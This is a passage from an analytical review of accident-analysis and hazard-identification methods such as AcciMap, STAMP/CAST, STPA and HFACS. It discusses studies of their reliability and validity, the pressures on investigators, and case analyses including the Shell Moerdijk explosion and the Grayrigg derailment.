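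*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared analyses by four teams that had done that work. The teams had independently published accounts of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes overlapped by 65 per cent between the two STAMP analyses and by 38 per cent between the two AcciMap analyses. This supports the workshop's ranking, although one pair of analyses per method is very limited evidence.

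In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) had three teams of Scottish patient safety staff apply AcciMap to the same case, in which a hospital had treated the wrong patient. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They identified factors close to the patient more consistently than factors higher up in the organisation. This is a problem for AcciMap because an investigator would use it mainly to find those higher-level factors.

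The methods for anticipating accidents do no better. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested three of them, STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022). EAST-BL examines what could happen if links in a network of tasks, people and information broke. Net-HARMS covers the risks in individual tasks and the new risks that arise when existing ones interact, which Hulme, Stanton and colleagues call emergent risks in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (2021). Participants applied the methods on two occasions. Their results showed weak to moderate consistency between the two occasions and weak to moderate agreement with an expert analysis, with no significant difference between the methods. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but this is an advantage only if the extra risks are real.

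### How good is the standard?

All these validity tests use an expert's opinion as the correct answer, so anything an analyst notices that the expert overlooked counts as a false alarm.

This seems to have happened in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat, Salmon and Goode. Two of the three wrote the expert analysis, and subject matter experts reviewed it. Participants using Net-HARMS matched it poorly, but subject matter experts who reviewed their false alarms judged that these might be credible risks. If five of the 15 false alarms in the earlier example were genuine factors, the analyst's score would rise from 0.26 to 0.39.

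Inexperience might explain why people disagreed with their own earlier analyses. A poor standard can't, because that comparison doesn't use one. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* calls its participants expert analysts, but only eight of the 30 reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap, two in CAST and none in AcciNet. They had about six hours of training, spread over three methods. The results are a fair guide to what a company's safety staff would produce after a short course, but a poor guide to what specialists who use CAST every month would produce. The researchers recommend testing such specialists.

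### Do simpler methods do better?

Low agreement between analysts would count against systemic methods specifically only if analysts using simpler methods agreed more. The best-studied method for comparison is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which is based on the Swiss cheese model. In that model each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS has 19 categories of cause in four tiers: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences.

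In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 people classify 95 causes from real accident reports. The participants were safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course on HFACS, according to a journal article with the same title by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016). The next table compares their agreement with the figures for the ten analysts of the Uber crash.

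| Method | Where analysts had to put each factor | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|
| **AcciMap** | One of 8 levels | 57% |
| **CAST** | One of 14 control or feedback mechanisms | 61% |
| **AcciNet** | One of 19 tasks | 49% |
| **HFACS** | One of 4 tiers | 85% |
| **HFACS** | One of 19 categories | 69% |

HFACS scores higher, though its users had much more training in a single method. The researchers had also picked five causes for each of the 19 categories, so every cause had an intended category. Even so, coders agreed poorly on some categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.82 for the physical environment but only 0.46 for decision errors. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, which covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, reports a similar range, from 0.44 to 0.83.

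Agreement falls sharply when people have to find the causes before classifying them. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 students on a military aviation safety course into 30 teams and gave each team the evidence from one of two accidents. The teams used the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS, which has nearly 150 detailed codes. They mostly agreed about which codes did not apply, but only 14.6 per cent of the codes that teams selected reached an average agreement of 50 per cent.

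A high overall agreement score can hide disagreement about individual codes. *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010) reported an overall agreement of 0.75 after correcting for chance, but at least half the raters agreed on only 22.5 per cent of the selected codes. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers on the system, known as HFACS, and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the good overall figures came from rejecting codes that obviously didn't apply, and that five of the six papers that examined agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped using the Department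 of Defense's version for its less serious ground accidents.

Shappell replied that the detailed codes were an addition to HFACS and not part of it. He also blamed poor results on too little training and on studies that made coders identify causes before classifying them. This is a reasonable defence of HFACS as a classification system, but it doesn't help investigators, who have to identify causes before they can classify them.

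Methods closer to fault trees have similar limits. In *Validity and consistency assessment of accident analysis methods in the petroleum industry*, Ahmadi, Mortazavi and colleagues (2019) had ten trained assessors apply six common methods, including the bowtie, to two real accidents. The bowtie joins a tree of causes leading to a hazardous event with a tree of its consequences. The most consistent method averaged about 70 per cent, not far above the 65 per cent overlap between the STAMP analyses of the *Sewol*. These percentages come from different accidents, tasks and ways of counting, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A fair test would give the same people the same raw evidence and equal training in, say, CAST and the bowtie. On the present figures, the objection that analysts disagree applies to accident investigation generally, and the case for singling out systemic methods is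 strongest for AcciMap's links.

### What you look for is what you find

Analysts might also agree only because they share a manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found such assumptions in each. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models. The causes that investigators found reflected the assumptions in their manual. Those causes then became the specific problems that the organisation fixed, a step the paper calls "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix".

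Hollnagel and his co-authors examined conventional manuals, but the argument applies just as well to systemic methods. A short article published by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists STAMP, falling dominoes and Swiss cheese among the predefined models that shape accident analysis, usually unnoticed. If two CAST analysts both search for missing feedback, both may report it, and their agreement will then count as reliability.

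The *Sewol* comparison fits this argument, since the two STAMP analyses shared 65 per cent of their causes, while STAMP and AcciMap shared only 8 per cent. Neither method is a standard for the other, although Filho and colleagues treat the 8 per cent figure as a measure of validity. Some of the gap may come from wording, since a missing inspection could appear as a failed control in one analysis and as a government-level factor in another. If most of the gap is real, the choice of method affected the reported causes more than the choice of analyst did.

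Two methods may identify different causes and both be correct, since a ferry can be overloaded and badly regulated at once. The worry is that a method may lead analysts to report the same kind of cause whether or not it was present. Researchers could test for this by writing two versions of an accident file, identical except that in one the operators received correct and timely feedback. If CAST analysts reported inadequate feedback equally often in both, the finding would be worthless as evidence about the accident. The same test would work for HFACS and poor supervision, or for FRAM and variability.

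### Teams, categories and the uses of disagreement

One reply to these results is that nobody should analyse a serious accident alone. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggests that groups might produce more stable results, but the evidence is discouraging. O'Connor and Walker's officers worked in teams and agreed no better than individuals had in earlier studies. The Scottish AcciMap teams differed by a factor of two in the number of links they drew. Discussion may help the members of a team agree, but different teams can still reach different conclusions.

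Pooling analyses that people have done separately looks more promising. In the study by Dallat and colleagues, individuals performed poorly, but their pooled results matched the expert analysis significantly better. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

Both can be right, depending on how the analysts' findings are combined. Suppose nine analysts like the one in the earlier example each pick half of the 40 genuine factors and a quarter of the other 60, and make their mistakes independently. A report that includes every factor that anyone picked will contain nearly all the genuine factors and about 55 of the others, and will score about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for a single analyst. A report that keeps only the factors picked by at least four analysts will contain about 30 genuine ones and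 10 others, and will score about 0.58. Real analysts who took the same course and read the same file will share some of their mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

Clearer categories should also help. Ahmadi and colleagues found that predefined causes and a logic tree improved consistency, and in the HFACS studies, agreement fell as the number of categories grew. But fewer categories also convey less information. Categories also don't establish which causes affected which others. The Queensland researchers suggest handling AcciMap's links with software that shows users the factors they have entered and prompts them to select the relationships between those factors.

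Another reply is that disagreement is useful. Engineers and managers see accidents in large organisations differently, and the false alarms that turned out to be credible risks show that a minority view can be worth having. An investigator who accepts this would publish how many analysts named each cause, and would look for more evidence on the disputed causes before dropping them. For example, if one analyst in nine blamed a confusing display, the investigator could have the display tested.

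This reply is most convincing when the disagreement reflects something stable, such as an analyst's profession or knowledge of the site. It is much less convincing for AcciMap's links, where 26 of the 30 participants had less than 60 per cent agreement with their own earlier analysis. They had the same evidence both times, so most of those changes were probably guesswork. Asking each analyst to repeat part of the work a few weeks later would help distinguish considered minority views from guesses.

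## Why are systemic findings hard to act on?

Critics say that systemic findings are too broad to show who should change what, even when analysts agree on every cause of an accident. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, asked safety experts how they analysed accidents and what kept systemic research from reaching them. Some answers were about the methods, but many were about money, time and the law.

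### What practitioners complain about

Underwood and Waterson interviewed 42 people in ten countries, for 70 minutes on average. The table shows what percentage of each group raised five of the main themes.

| | All (42) | Accident investigators (9) | Health and safety professionals (17) | Human factors experts (10) | Researchers (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The need for accountability affects the analysis** | 45% | 56% | 41% | 30% | 67% |
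| **Models are not made for practitioners** | 43% | 33% | 24% | 80% | 50% |
| **Methods need empirical validation** | 38% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 50% |
| **Research is too conceptual** | 26% | 56% | 12% | 30% | 17% |
| **Analysis takes time** | 26% | 44% | 6% | 40% | 33% |

These percentages are a rough guide at best. The researchers used a convenience sample of people they could reach, and warn that it doesn't represent the profession. The 56 per cent who found research too conceptual were five of the nine investigators. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 86 per cent. The table also counts only people who brought up a topic in conversation, and more might have agreed if asked directly.

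Underwood and Waterson point out that most of these problems would hold back any new method. Most of the practitioners also hadn't heard of STAMP, FRAM or AcciMap, and five took "systemic" to mean "systematic". The survey is therefore better evidence about why few people use the methods than about what happens to the findings of those who do.

Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, came closer to that question. They consulted 29 experts, 11 in interviews and 18 in two focus groups. The focus groups tried out the ideas behind FRAM on a railway procedure in which a signaller closes a stretch of line so that maintenance staff can work on it. Eight participants thought FRAM helped analysts make more detailed recommendations, and eight found it slow and complicated. In both cases five of the eight had prior experience of FRAM,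 so the complaint did not come only from beginners. One participant called the outcome "too vague for practical use". Another objected that FRAM doesn't show which function is most critical or most likely to fail. That is a serious drawback if managers want "hard numbers" before they spend money, as one practitioner reported.

*'Accident investigation in the wild'* (Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite, 2015) reports a small trial of STAMP in which six participants analysed data from a realistic simulated investigation, part of which took place in the field. The paper concludes that practitioners would find STAMP more acceptable if it were easier to use and produced better diagrams. With six participants and no real accident, the trial could identify faults in the method but could not show whether a company would act on the results.

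### Where an investigation should stop

James Reason, the psychologist who devised the Swiss cheese model, described the logical problem long before these surveys. His paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributed several disasters to many causal factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Such factors are but-for causes, meaning that the accident would not have happened without them, and their number is unlimited. The accident at Three Mile Island would not have happened if nobody had built the plant. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the example of an injured worker who would have been unhurt if they had not been at work that day.

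Every investigator needs a rule for when to stop tracing causes, and many follow one without noticing. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* repeats Rasmussen's explanation of why so many inquiries end with an operator's mistake. An investigator can trace a burst pipe back to corrosion and the corrosion back to water, but it is much harder to trace events back through a person's decision.

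Hopkins's own rule is to keep the but-for causes that somebody can control. He thinks the Swiss cheese model is useful because it does this. Somebody could have maintained each failed layer of defence, and the accident would not have happened if any one layer had held. Leveson had dismissed the model as a new version of an old theory in which accidents unfold like falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas a failed defence is only necessary for the accident. An investigator who looks for necessary causes only has to find changes that would have prevented the last accident and are likely to prevent others like it, not predict when the next one will happen.

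Hopkins also thinks hindsight is a problem mainly for people who want to assign blame, and that someone who wants to prevent the next accident should use everything learned since the last one. He is right about facts that nobody knew at the time, such as an unsuspected chemical reaction. But hindsight also distorts people's judgement of which facts mattered, as Fischhoff found, and an investigator who misjudges that will fix the wrong thing.

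The control rule is also not very selective. An employer controls the roster, so the injured worker's presence satisfies it, but giving the shift to someone else would have exposed that person to the same hazard. An investigator therefore also has to ask whether a change would make other accidents less likely. The rule also doesn't specify whose control counts, and a government can restore a budget that a plant manager can't.

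A long list of but-for causes is less of a burden than critics suggest if fixing any one of them would help. Suppose an accident happens only when four independent safeguards fail at once, and each is out of action 10 per cent of the time. All four are then out together 0.01 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate of any one safeguard halves the risk, whether that safeguard is near to the accident or remote from it, so a company may as well start with the one that is cheapest to improve.

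Now suppose that budget cuts doubled all four failure rates, to 20 per cent. The chance that all four safeguards are out at the same time would rise 16-fold, to one in 625. Reversing the cuts would remove about 94 per cent of that risk, while halving the failure rate of one safeguard would remove 50 per cent. That difference is the best reason to look beyond the safeguards themselves. Hopkins similarly notes that defences are often not fully independent, and that asking why they were missing leads to organisational causes, possibly only a few.

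The argument depends on knowing that the cuts doubled the failure rates, which an investigation of one accident will rarely establish. Reason, whose own model had encouraged investigators to look for remote causes, asked in later talks whether the emphasis on them had gone too far. He thought they had little causal specificity. Budget pressure, for example, affects many organisations that never have a disaster, as it did other Ontario towns at the time of the Walkerton outbreak. Repairing a safeguard brings a limited but fairly certain benefit, while removing a remote cause could do far more good, or none if the investigator has misjudged its effect.

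### Findings without a lever

Some findings are hard to act on because they don't identify anything a particular person could change. Valeri Legasov, the Soviet chemist who helped investigate Chernobyl, came to see the accident as the culmination of years of economic mismanagement throughout the country. He may have been right, but the manager of another reactor could not have acted on that conclusion.

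STAMP has a similar problem at its most general. Leveson writes that every accident has the same root cause, inadequate design or operation of the safety controls. An analyst who stopped there would have told the company nothing. CAST is supposed to prevent this by making the analyst ask what each controller, from the people running the equipment up to the regulator, was responsible for, what each did, and why that seemed reasonable.

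Findings about interactions can be specific. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that a signal from the legs would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but there was still an obvious change to make. The software could have ignored signals from the legs until the craft was close to the ground.

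Participants in the railway exercise also identified four specific ways a signaller could end up closing the wrong stretch of line. Somebody might request the closure with the wrong details, or confirm wrong details. The signaller might put the reminder that a line is closed in the wrong place, or fail to check that there was enough distance between trains. A railway company could add a check at any of these steps.

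When a finding is vague, the cause is usually its wording, not that it concerns several parts of a system. Staff can't tell what to change from "Communication was poor", but "Nobody repeated the location back to the signaller" suggests a specific task, and an inspector could check a year later whether they had started repeating locations back.

Specific recommendations can still be a burden if there are too many. Macleod, in *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis*, recalls managing a hazardous site where near misses kept happening even though everyone was committed to safety. Each investigation produced so many new recommendations that carrying them out threatened the site's existing good practices. This is a danger with CAST because analysts are supposed to continue until they understand every contributor. If staff receive forty recommendations but have time for only five, and the method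 doesn't rank its findings, whoever reads the report has to choose among them.

### Levers that belong to somebody else

An investigator may know what should change but have no authority to change it, or may be unable to get the evidence. Underwood and Waterson note that an equipment supplier may keep its documents confidential, and that a junior investigator may not be able to interview senior managers. One accident investigator told them that, for lack of funding, there was a 14 in 15 chance of not attending an investigation that ought to be attended. Some practitioners had to enter their results in databases built around chains of cause and effect, and one had to convert the systemic evidence he or she had collected into a format that did not accommodate it.

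Researchers have widened the search for the causes of accidents. Underwood and Waterson cite as an example Dekker's work on drift into failure, which encourages analysts to look at political and social conditions across the world. They expect that accident investigations will still be unable to correct such conditions, at least in the short term, and accept that some research findings may have no practical use.

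Part of the solution is to match the investigation to the causes it is likely to find. After Walkerton, a public inquiry investigated the Ontario government, which a water company could hardly have done.

An organisation can also protect itself against a pressure that it can't remove. Alaska Airlines couldn't end competition over fares, but it could have refused to lengthen the interval between greasings of the tail screw until its mechanics had recorded how quickly the thread was wearing. That would have made the commercial pressure much less dangerous. A remote cause can be worth reporting to people who have no control over it, as long as the report also includes what they can do about its effects.

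### When somebody has to be blamed

Underwood and Waterson's participants raised accountability more often than any other theme. A human factors expert described an analysis done mainly to establish whether a prosecution was likely to succeed. An accident investigator said that managers who investigate their own accidents will not examine themselves or their superiors. Clients had told a health and safety professional to use their analysis tools in ways that kept "black spots" off their safety records. A chain of events that ends with an operator suits all these purposes better than a diagram in which many people share the responsibility.

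Leveson answers that blame is a matter for the courts. She argues that punishing people may be satisfying but leaves in place whatever led them to act as they did, and that the fear of punishment encourages witnesses to hide information. Separate investigations for safety and for prosecution are a sensible way to deal with this, at least where a country can afford both. A company that investigates its own accident can't separate the two so easily, because its lawyers and insurers will read the same report.

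An investigator can take systemic causes seriously and still conclude that one person behaved badly, so blame is not always a distraction. Perrow thought that key people in finance before 2008 knew what risks they were imposing on others. If he was right, a report that spread the responsibility evenly would have been both wrong and convenient for those people.

*What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) describes the ideal that all these pressures disturb: investigators find the causes, and the organisation then fixes them. Cognitive and political biases lead people away from this ideal, and Lundberg and colleagues think many other influences do too. They are surprised that safety specialists rarely apply modern accident models to the work of investigation itself. Investigators also face conflicting goals and have too little time and money, and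 they adjust to these conditions much as operators do.

In a summary of the paper, the safety writer Ben Hutchinson quotes its warning against believing in "the rationality – but not the sensibility" of investigations. He says that choosing a reasonable fix from the possible ones may be a practical kind of rationality. For example, a company may be right to first remove a minor cause that it can deal with this month, as long as it doesn't then close the investigation and treat the major causes as solved.

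### How a finding gets an owner

Leveson's analysis of an explosion at a Shell chemical plant shows how CAST can turn a systemic finding into a task for somebody. On 3 June 2014, staff at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst. They had to soak the catalyst pellets in liquid ethylbenzene and then warm the unit. Shell had believed since a test in 1977 that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had later changed.

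This time some of the pellets stayed dry, overheated and began to react with the liquid, which produced gas. An automatic device had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off excess gas. The device worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until a reactor exploded, followed by a separation vessel. The blast injured two people working nearby and threw debris as far as 800 metres.

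An investigator looking for a human error could have stopped after finding that the operators heated the unit too fast. The design specified a temperature rise of 30°C an hour. The operators and a process engineer had agreed on 50°C an hour, and when the unit seemed to be warming too slowly, an operator added more heat and exceeded the agreed rate.

Leveson asked why 50°C had seemed reasonable. The limit of 30°C was in a design book by Shell Projects and Technology, the part of the company that had designed the plant. But the operators at Moerdijk who wrote the restart instructions found the book too detailed and complicated to use. They based the 2014 instructions largely on those from 2011, which were based on those from 2007, and over the years the limit had dropped out. Shell Projects and Technology approved the instructions without it. The two people in charge of the restart had never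 restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happened once every three or four years.

The table shows some of the recommendations that Leveson drew from this history and from her analysis of the catalyst.

| Finding | Who can act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators could not understand the design book** | Shell Projects and Technology | Make it understandable to the people who write the instructions |
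| **The designers approved incomplete instructions** | Shell Projects and Technology | Improve the review so that it catches omissions |
| **Nobody at the plant caught the missing limit** | Plant safety management | Have knowledgeable people check all instructions, using the hazard analysis |
| **The operators lacked experience of this restart** | Operations management | Assign people with the required skills |
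| **The catalyst's maker did not point out a change in its composition** | Shell and its suppliers | Change the contracts so that suppliers report critical changes |

Each recommendation has an owner, and for most of them an auditor could check whether they had been carried out. The contract is a good way to address a cause outside the company. Shell could not control how its supplier made the catalyst, but it could require the supplier to report changes.

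Other recommendations in the same analysis are much weaker. Leveson writes that safety management at the plant "needs to be made more effective", which no auditor could check. She leaves it to a chemical engineer to fix the physical design. She also could not find out why managers had given the restart to people without the right experience, and the remedy depends on the reason. If nobody at the plant had the experience, Shell needed to train someone, but training operators would not have solved the problem if the managers didn't know about the requirement.

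Restoring the missing limit would not have been enough either. Nitrogen had to flow through the unit to spread the liquid over the pellets. The design called for 475 kilograms an hour, and on the night of the accident the flow was 240. After the explosion, Shell worked out that the unit needed about 1,700, so operators who followed the design book would still have used far too little. A clearer book therefore probably matters less than Leveson's recommendation to retest old assumptions whenever something changes, including the belief that ethylbenzene was safe.

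Leveson wrote the analysis for a European benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report and had to guess parts of Shell's organisation. The analysis is good evidence that a systemic finding can lead to a definite task, but it can't show that Shell carried out the tasks or that a simpler method would have produced worse ones.

### Removing the hazard

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow's theory is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

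But engineers have other options, and Dulac and colleagues argue that the most cost-effective often make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or make parts less dependent on each other. Connectors that fit only the right socket reduce wiring mistakes without giving operators anything more to understand.

Some protections also work when nobody knows what will go wrong. A shipping company can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. This is a strong reply to Perrow's argument that nobody can anticipate the interactions that cause system accidents. However, lifeboats limit the harm rather than prevent the accident, and some accidents leave no time to use them.

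Dulac and colleagues add that simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They don't show how often this is true, and they concede that people choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more and run more efficiently. They also acknowledge that how much performance to give up for safety is partly a moral and political question, so an engineer can't settle it alone. Their criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended such redesigns himself. He disagrees with them mainly about what to do when the redesigned system could still kill hundreds of people.

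For such cases his advice is to abandon the technology. Critics may find that unacceptable, but it is actionable, because a government can refuse licences without knowing which valve or memo will contribute to the next accident. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, which shows that a large industrial country can abandon the technology. Whether people end up safer depends on how dangerous the reactors were and on what generates the electricity instead.

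## Do systemic methods outperform simpler ones?

Systemic methods take time to learn, and analysts who use them often disagree with each other. They would still be worth using if they helped people prevent more accidents than simpler methods do. The table ranks the kinds of evidence that could show this, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence for a method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| **Analysts report more findings** | The extra findings may be wrong or trivial |
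| **Experts accept the extra findings** | Experts may share the analysts' assumptions |
| **Analysts identify hazards that really occur** | They may have listed so many that some were bound to occur |
| **Organisations adopt the fixes** | The fixes may not work |
| **Organisations that use the method have fewer accidents** | They may be safer for other reasons |

Most comparisons count findings or ask users for opinions. Both are weaker evidence than the other kinds in the table. A few comparisons use problems that actually occurred. None of the comparisons below measured accident rates.

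### One accident, several methods

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. It derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, where the bars holding them in position had worked loose and broken. An inspection due five days earlier should have caught the problem, but the manager who had volunteered to do it forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed it as done.

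Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP, and a model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau had developed from the Swiss cheese model. All three led them to examine the whole system, from the track up to the regulator, and how its parts affected one another. STAMP dealt most explicitly with the system's structure and with feedback that managers lacked, but took about twice as long as either of the others. The Australian model and AcciMap each produced a single diagram, which is easier to explain to people outside the investigation. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable, and that systemic methods were an evolution from it rather than a complete change.

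This is some evidence against the view that simpler models keep investigators from seeing organisational causes. But the comparison could not show which method is better at finding causes. Underwood carried out both the STAMP analysis and the one based on the Swiss cheese model, so anything he noticed in one could carry over to the other. All three analyses relied on the same official report, so none could reveal a cause that the investigators had not recorded. For example, the report had nothing on national government, so that level of the AcciMap stayed empty.

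Underwood and Waterson also judged the methods partly by how well they covered the concepts of systems theory, which STAMP was designed to cover. They did not ask which analysis would have led to better-maintained points. They described the Australian model as empirically validated because the Bureau had used it since 2002, but long use shows only that investigators find a model workable.

The European Union's Major Accident Hazards Bureau organised a larger comparison, the exercise for which Leveson analysed the explosion at Moerdijk. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) reports that eleven teams of volunteers signed up and six finished. Between them they used 18 methods on accidents they mostly chose themselves, including the Fukushima meltdown and the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The organisers did not intend to pick a best method, and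 the results could not have shown which was best, because most of the methods were each used by only one team and the accidents differed.

The teams' ratings of the methods are a poor guide. Two teams said that different analysts using AcciMap would reach more or less the same results, but the Queensland analysts of the Uber crash did not. The Buncefield team reported that AcciMap took weeks and CAST took days, whereas AcciMap was quicker than CAST in the Grayrigg analysis. According to Wood's *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop*, the Buncefield team was three people who applied four methods to the same accident. An analyst who has already studied an accident with two or three methods will probably find the next one quicker.

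The Joint Research Centre (2018) published the Moerdijk team's working notes, which record a disagreement about what would count as proof. Leveson wrote that in dozens of evaluations CAST had provided "much more useful information than other methods". Two of the other three analysts asked for proof of this. The third, Tanja Heinimaa, thought the choice of method should depend on the purpose, and that a fault tree could be very good for examining a narrow technical question, but not an organisation.

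Leveson's analysis points to a benefit that such comparisons can't measure. Leveson worked from the finished accident report and repeatedly found questions it did not answer. An investigator who asks those questions while witnesses and records are still available may learn something that could not be learned from the report later. To test this, researchers would have to give different methods to separate teams at the start of a real or simulated investigation and compare the evidence each team collected.

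### Experiments on finding hazards

The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and the engineer John Thomas, makes bolder claims for STPA, the method for anticipating accidents. It states that in every comparison, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods did and many more, often ones that involve software or in which nothing fails. It adds that STPA takes much less time and money. Ossi Teikari, who reviewed the methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, made the more modest claim that experience with STPA had been very positive and that in some systems it had revealed faults that traditional methods missed.

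The traditional methods include fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst who draws a fault tree starts from a harmful outcome and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In FMEA, the analyst takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. Both methods concentrate on failures, so one would expect them to miss accidents like the one at the English chemical reactor, where every part worked as specified.

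Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran what they believed to be the first controlled experiment comparing all three methods. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or the device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The task was to list the software's safety requirements, meaning things it must or must not do. Students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to complete it.

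| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the requirements reported** | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| **Share of the types of requirement covered** | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| **Average time** | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students reported more requirements with STPA, but it did not save them time. They spent 23 per cent longer on it than on FMEA and reported about 36 per cent more requirements, so they reported only about 10 per cent more per minute. The advantage over fault trees was larger, at about 45 per cent more per minute. The average time for STPA was close to the two-hour limit, so some groups may have run out of time.

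The experiment doesn't show how many of the requirements were correct. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's total by the combined total for all three methods, rather than by the number on an independent list of what the software needed, so a mistaken requirement raised a method's score as much as a correct one. The three shares add up to 100 per cent. If no two lists had a requirement in common, the students using STPA missed everything the other students found, contrary to the Handbook's claim. If the researchers counted shared requirements more than once, the percentages only compare the lengths of the lists.

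Each group handed in a joint list, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. One particularly able group or easy system could have shifted the averages considerably. The researchers were not entirely neutral, since a member of their research group was developing software for STPA. They did not tell the students the hypotheses, which removes one source of bias.

*Experience with STPA* (2018), a Norwegian study, gives another reason to be careful with counts. It compared STPA with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a process and asks how each step could deviate from the plan. The comparison covered a single function and used the results of earlier HAZOP workshops. Four hazards from HAZOP corresponded to nine unsafe control actions from STPA, so counts alone would suggest that STPA had found more than twice as much, although both sets covered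 the same problems.

The HAZOP workshops also identified one hazard that STPA missed, which shows that STPA does not always cover everything the older methods do. Many more hazards appeared only in the STPA results, so the comparison still favours STPA for identifying possible hazards. But the one it missed suggests that an organisation should not give up its older method altogether.

Industry practitioners saw less difference between methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes one-day workshops in 2021 in which practitioners tried four methods. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal mine and a remotely operated coal plant, and eight or nine practitioners attended each one. Two methods were traditional: FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks how serious each failure is,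 and HAZID, a structured discussion of what could go wrong. The others were STPA and SAfER, which examines how people might decide what to do in normal and abnormal situations.

Hassall and colleagues report that each method identified similar information. The table gives the participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | HAZID | FMECA | SAfER | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ease of learning** | 3.78 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
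| **Overall effectiveness** | 3.78 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.83 |

SAfER's effectiveness rating was the highest, but it was 0.26 above the lowest, a gap that would disappear if about one participant in four had rated SAfER a point lower. The organisers had no ratings from after the haul truck workshop, so at most 17 people supplied the final scores. Hassall had helped to develop SAfER, and no workshop had time to complete a SAfER analysis.

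The workshops always used the methods in the same order, HAZID first and STPA last, with about 75 minutes for each. By the time participants reached STPA, they had discussed the same system for most of a day. This may have made STPA look better, because participants could reuse earlier ideas, or worse, because they were tired and had already mentioned the obvious hazards. Varying the order between workshops would have reduced this problem.

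Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was effective alone. They suggested starting with the kind of diagram STPA requires, which had helped participants see how people and machines interacted, and then using parts of other methods to find and rank the risks. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it. The combination would take longer than any one method, so a fair test would give users of the single methods the same total time.

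### Blind tests and nuclear controls

A long list of hazards is more impressive if it includes one that caused a real problem. Researchers can test whether a method finds such hazards by giving analysts the design of a system that later had a problem, without telling them what happened. The *STPA Handbook* mentions cases in which only the analysts using STPA found the cause of an accident that none of the analysts knew about.

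In the slides *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), Thomas describes a blind test of this kind on the controls for a pump system that supplies emergency cooling water to a reactor. The system had had a problem in operation although no component had failed, and analysts using STPA identified the problem. FMEA and fault trees are weakest at finding such problems, so STPA ought to do well in cases like this.

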